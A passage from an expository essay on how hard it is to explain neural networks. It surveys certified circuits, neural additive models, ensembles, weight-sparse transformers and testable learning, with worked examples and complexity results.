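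Under the same condition, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the match. If every blocking set had two members, this would be the vertex-cover problem, with components as vertices and blocking sets as edges. The general problem is also NP-complete, though modern solvers often handle it well. Hadad and colleagues used blocking sets of up to three components to calculate lower bounds on circuit size for 50 images of digits. Some of the circuits they had found were as small as the bound allowed.

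This approach scales poorly. The verifier's task is itself NP-hard, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. For the digits, the search took about 20 seconds per neuron. At that rate, finding one circuit in a network with a million neurons would take about 230 days, even if each check were no harder than in a network of 31 neurons.

### Models that are easier to explain

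Another option is to explain only models with a convenient structure. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study models of the form

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

where each $f_i$ is a small neural network that receives a single feature. The model outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. As noted earlier, the hard step in explaining such models is finding each component's highest or lowest value. The new algorithm gives that step to a verifier, which can manage it because each component is small and has only one input. As with the certified circuits, an explanation has to hold only for feature values close to the present ones.

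Suppose a model approves a loan with a total of 3.2. Changing the four features within the permitted range could lower the total by at most 2.5, 1.1, 1 and 0.9 respectively. If the first feature is held fixed, the others can lower the total by at most 3, so the first feature alone is a sufficient reason. But a search that frees the first feature at the start can't free any other, because freeing even the fourth would let the total fall by 3.4. The search ends with an explanation of three features, none of which it can drop.

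The algorithm avoids this problem by ranking the features by their possible loss, as one can for a perceptron. The verifier only needs to compute each loss precisely enough to settle the ranking. A binary search then finds how many features to fix. For 30 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model. The result is provably the smallest sufficient reason.

On three standard data sets about cancer diagnosis and credit, the new algorithm's explanations contained 3.8 to 5.6 features on average, while dropping features in the order listed left 12.4 to 16.6. The new algorithm was also faster on two of the data sets, taking 36 seconds instead of 635 on the cancer data, but slower on the third, taking 318 seconds instead of 146. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds and gave even shorter explanations on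 the two credit data sets, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient on one and 25% on the other.

An additive model can't represent interactions between features, so it can't learn even the rule for the row of four cameras. Cameras 1 and 3 together keep the building safe, as do 2 and 4, but 1 and 2 don't, and neither do 3 and 4. In an additive model, the totals for the two safe configurations must add up to the same number as the totals for the two unsafe ones, because each pair of configurations contains every camera once working and once broken. But the first sum would have to be at least 0 and the second below 0, so they can't be equal.

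Combining simple models restores some of the missing interactions, but it can quickly make explanation hard again. In an ensemble, several models vote on the output. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* whether the difficulty comes from the size of these models, their number or their type. They found that explanation remains intractable even if every model has a constant size, so size is not the cause. The effect of the number of models depends on their type.

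With just two linear models (the perceptrons of the first section), finding the fewest feature changes that flip the output is NP-complete, and checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Two thresholds are enough to encode the subset-sum problem, as with a perceptron and a realistic-input indicator. The neural additive model avoids this because it applies only one threshold.

For a fixed number of decision trees, both of the problems that are hard for two linear models take polynomial time, as does computing Shapley values for independent features. Each input ends at one leaf of each tree, so an algorithm can go through all combinations of leaves. With $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations, which is a million for three trees of 100 leaves but $10^{200}$ for 100 such trees. Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains NP-hard even for a single tree.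 Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

None of these guarantees requires a distribution over models, and anyone can check from a model's structure whether it belongs to a tractable class. But language models belong to none of these classes. Reducing the number of neural networks in an ensemble does not make explanation tractable either, because the ensemble is equivalent to one larger network.

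### Training networks to have few connections

Developers could instead keep a general architecture and train it to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly 0. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to 0, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

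They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Their pruning method learns which neurons and channels it can freeze at their average activity without harming performance on the task. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the full sparse model,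 and long lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match dense models' efficiency. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey, still lists this limit. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense models, with some early success in using a feature of the sparse model to steer the dense one.

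The evidence that sparse models are easier to explain is experimental. Sparsity by itself does not put networks in a tractable class. In the camera network with 2,000 cameras, each hidden unit has a non-zero weight on only 2 of the 2,000 features, or one in 1,000. Limiting each feature's connections doesn't help either, because vertex cover remains NP-complete even if no camera has more than three corridors. If training for sparsity does make explanation easier, it must be because of which sparse networks training finds, so a proof would still need a model of typical trained networks.

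The circuits also lack certificates. Gao and colleagues removed some superfluous nodes by hand, and say that freezing nodes at their average activity is an imperfect test of whether a circuit shows what the model does. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication of their main results and evidence that the pruned circuits may not reflect the model's "true computations".

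Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task. They set a weight to 0, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A good rule restores nearly all the lost performance, while its opposite restores almost none. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in one of Gao's sparse models reliably passed this test, as did 9.6% in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helped considerably, but at least 85% of the sampled weights still had no reliable short description.

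### Testing the assumption

One could also keep an algorithm that needs an assumption and test whether the assumption holds, instead of choosing or training special networks. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) introduced this idea for learning, where it is called testable learning. One of the paper's problems is to find a perceptron that predicts labels nearly as well as the best one, even if someone has corrupted some of the labels. Algorithms can do this in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy if the inputs are Gaussian, but no comparably fast algorithm is known for arbitrary inputs.

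They pair the learner with a tester, which examines the data and either accepts or rejects. The pair must meet two conditions:

- Whatever the data, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error is more than $\varepsilon$ above that of the best perceptron.
- If the inputs really are Gaussian, the tester probably accepts.

No finite sample can confirm that data are Gaussian in the strict sense statisticians often use, but the learner doesn't need this. It fits a polynomial, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that a suitable polynomial exists whenever certain averages, such as those of $x_i^2$ and $x_i^2x_j^2$, are close to their Gaussian values. The tester only has to estimate these averages. Data that pass the test may be far from Gaussian in other ways, but the learner's answer is still good.

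For perceptrons, the test adds little to the running time. The pair takes about $n^{1/\varepsilon^4}$ steps, compared with $n^{1/\varepsilon^2}$ for learning alone, ignoring smaller factors, and follow-up work has closed that gap. But testing can also take far more steps than learning. A monotone function is one whose output never falls from 1 to 0 when an input feature rises from 0 to 1. If all inputs are equally likely, an algorithm can learn such functions in about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps for a fixed accuracy, but every tester-learner pair needs about $2^n$. For 100 features, that is $2^{10}$ steps versus $2^{100}$, ignoring constants in the exponents. So even if someone found a distribution over networks that made explanation easy, there might be no practical test for it.

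A similar test for explanation would receive the weights $W$ and an input $x$. Let $T$ be the tester and $A$ the algorithm that produces the explanation. The first condition becomes

$$\Pr\big[T(W,x)\ \text{accepts and}\ A(W,x)\ \text{is wrong}\big] \le \eta \quad \text{for every } W \text{ and } x,$$

where $\eta$ is small and the only randomness is in the two algorithms. With $\eta = 0$, this is the errorless heuristic from the section on training, which may answer "I don't know" but is never wrong. Because an explainer has only one network, the test must look for a property of that network, as the first section suggested.

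Such a test is easy to design for vertex-cover networks. It reads the corridors off the weights and checks whether the cameras can be divided into two groups so that every corridor runs from one group to the other. If they can, a classic algorithm finds the smallest vertex cover in polynomial time, along with a proof that no smaller one exists. The row of four cameras passes because cameras 1 and 3 can form one group and 2 and 4 the other. The proof in this case is that corridors 1-2 and 3-4 share no camera, so any cover needs at least two. Three cameras joined in a triangle fail the test even though their smallest cover is easy to find, so failing does not mean that a network is hard to explain.

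Some parts of such a test already exist for other networks. The wiring shows whether a model is additive, and Bassan and colleagues have an algorithm that works for every additive model, but ordinary training doesn't produce additive models. Hadad and colleagues can check circuits of ordinarily trained networks, but their verifier's running time has no polynomial bound, and the lower bounds that might show a circuit is the smallest depend on the idealised condition. The condition that Nelson and colleagues measured on sparse autoencoders doesn't help find smallest circuits or sufficient reasons.

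### Is a model of typical networks still needed?

Someone who relies on a particular network may not care whether other networks are easy to explain. If a verifier proves that a circuit matches this network on the relevant inputs, the proof holds however the network was made, whereas a model of typical networks might soon be out of date as training methods change.

Developers can also influence whether a network passes. They can choose an additive model for a credit decision, or retrain a network with a different seed if it fails. If half of all training runs produced a network that passed, a developer would need two runs on average. The developer would need to know roughly how often networks pass, but wouldn't need a formula for their weights.

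But certificates for tested networks can't be used by themselves to predict results for the next one. Hadad and colleagues certified circuits for about 100 sets of images per task, all in the same network. Those results don't show how a second network trained on the same data would behave, and even within the same network, each certificate applies only to its own set of images. When the verifier runs out of time, the user learns only that this verifier didn't find an answer.

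If 100 networks trained independently with the same recipe were tested and all passed, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of networks from that recipe would fail. However, this prediction is about the distribution that the recipe defines, and it applies only to networks of the size tested.

A test for weights needs a distribution too. A tester that rejects every network meets the condition above perfectly, since it never accepts a network on which the explanation is wrong. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan rule out useless testers of this type by requiring acceptance when the inputs are Gaussian. The corresponding requirement for explanation would be

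$$\Pr_{(W,x)\sim D_n}\big[T(W,x)\ \text{accepts}\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon(n),$$

where $D_n$ is again a distribution over typical instances of size $n$. The role of the distribution is smaller than before, because a mistaken choice of $D_n$ can make the test reject too often but can't make an accepted explanation wrong. Researchers can also estimate the acceptance rate by experiment for sizes that developers have already trained. For a much larger network, a developer would have to pay for the training before finding out whether the network passes.
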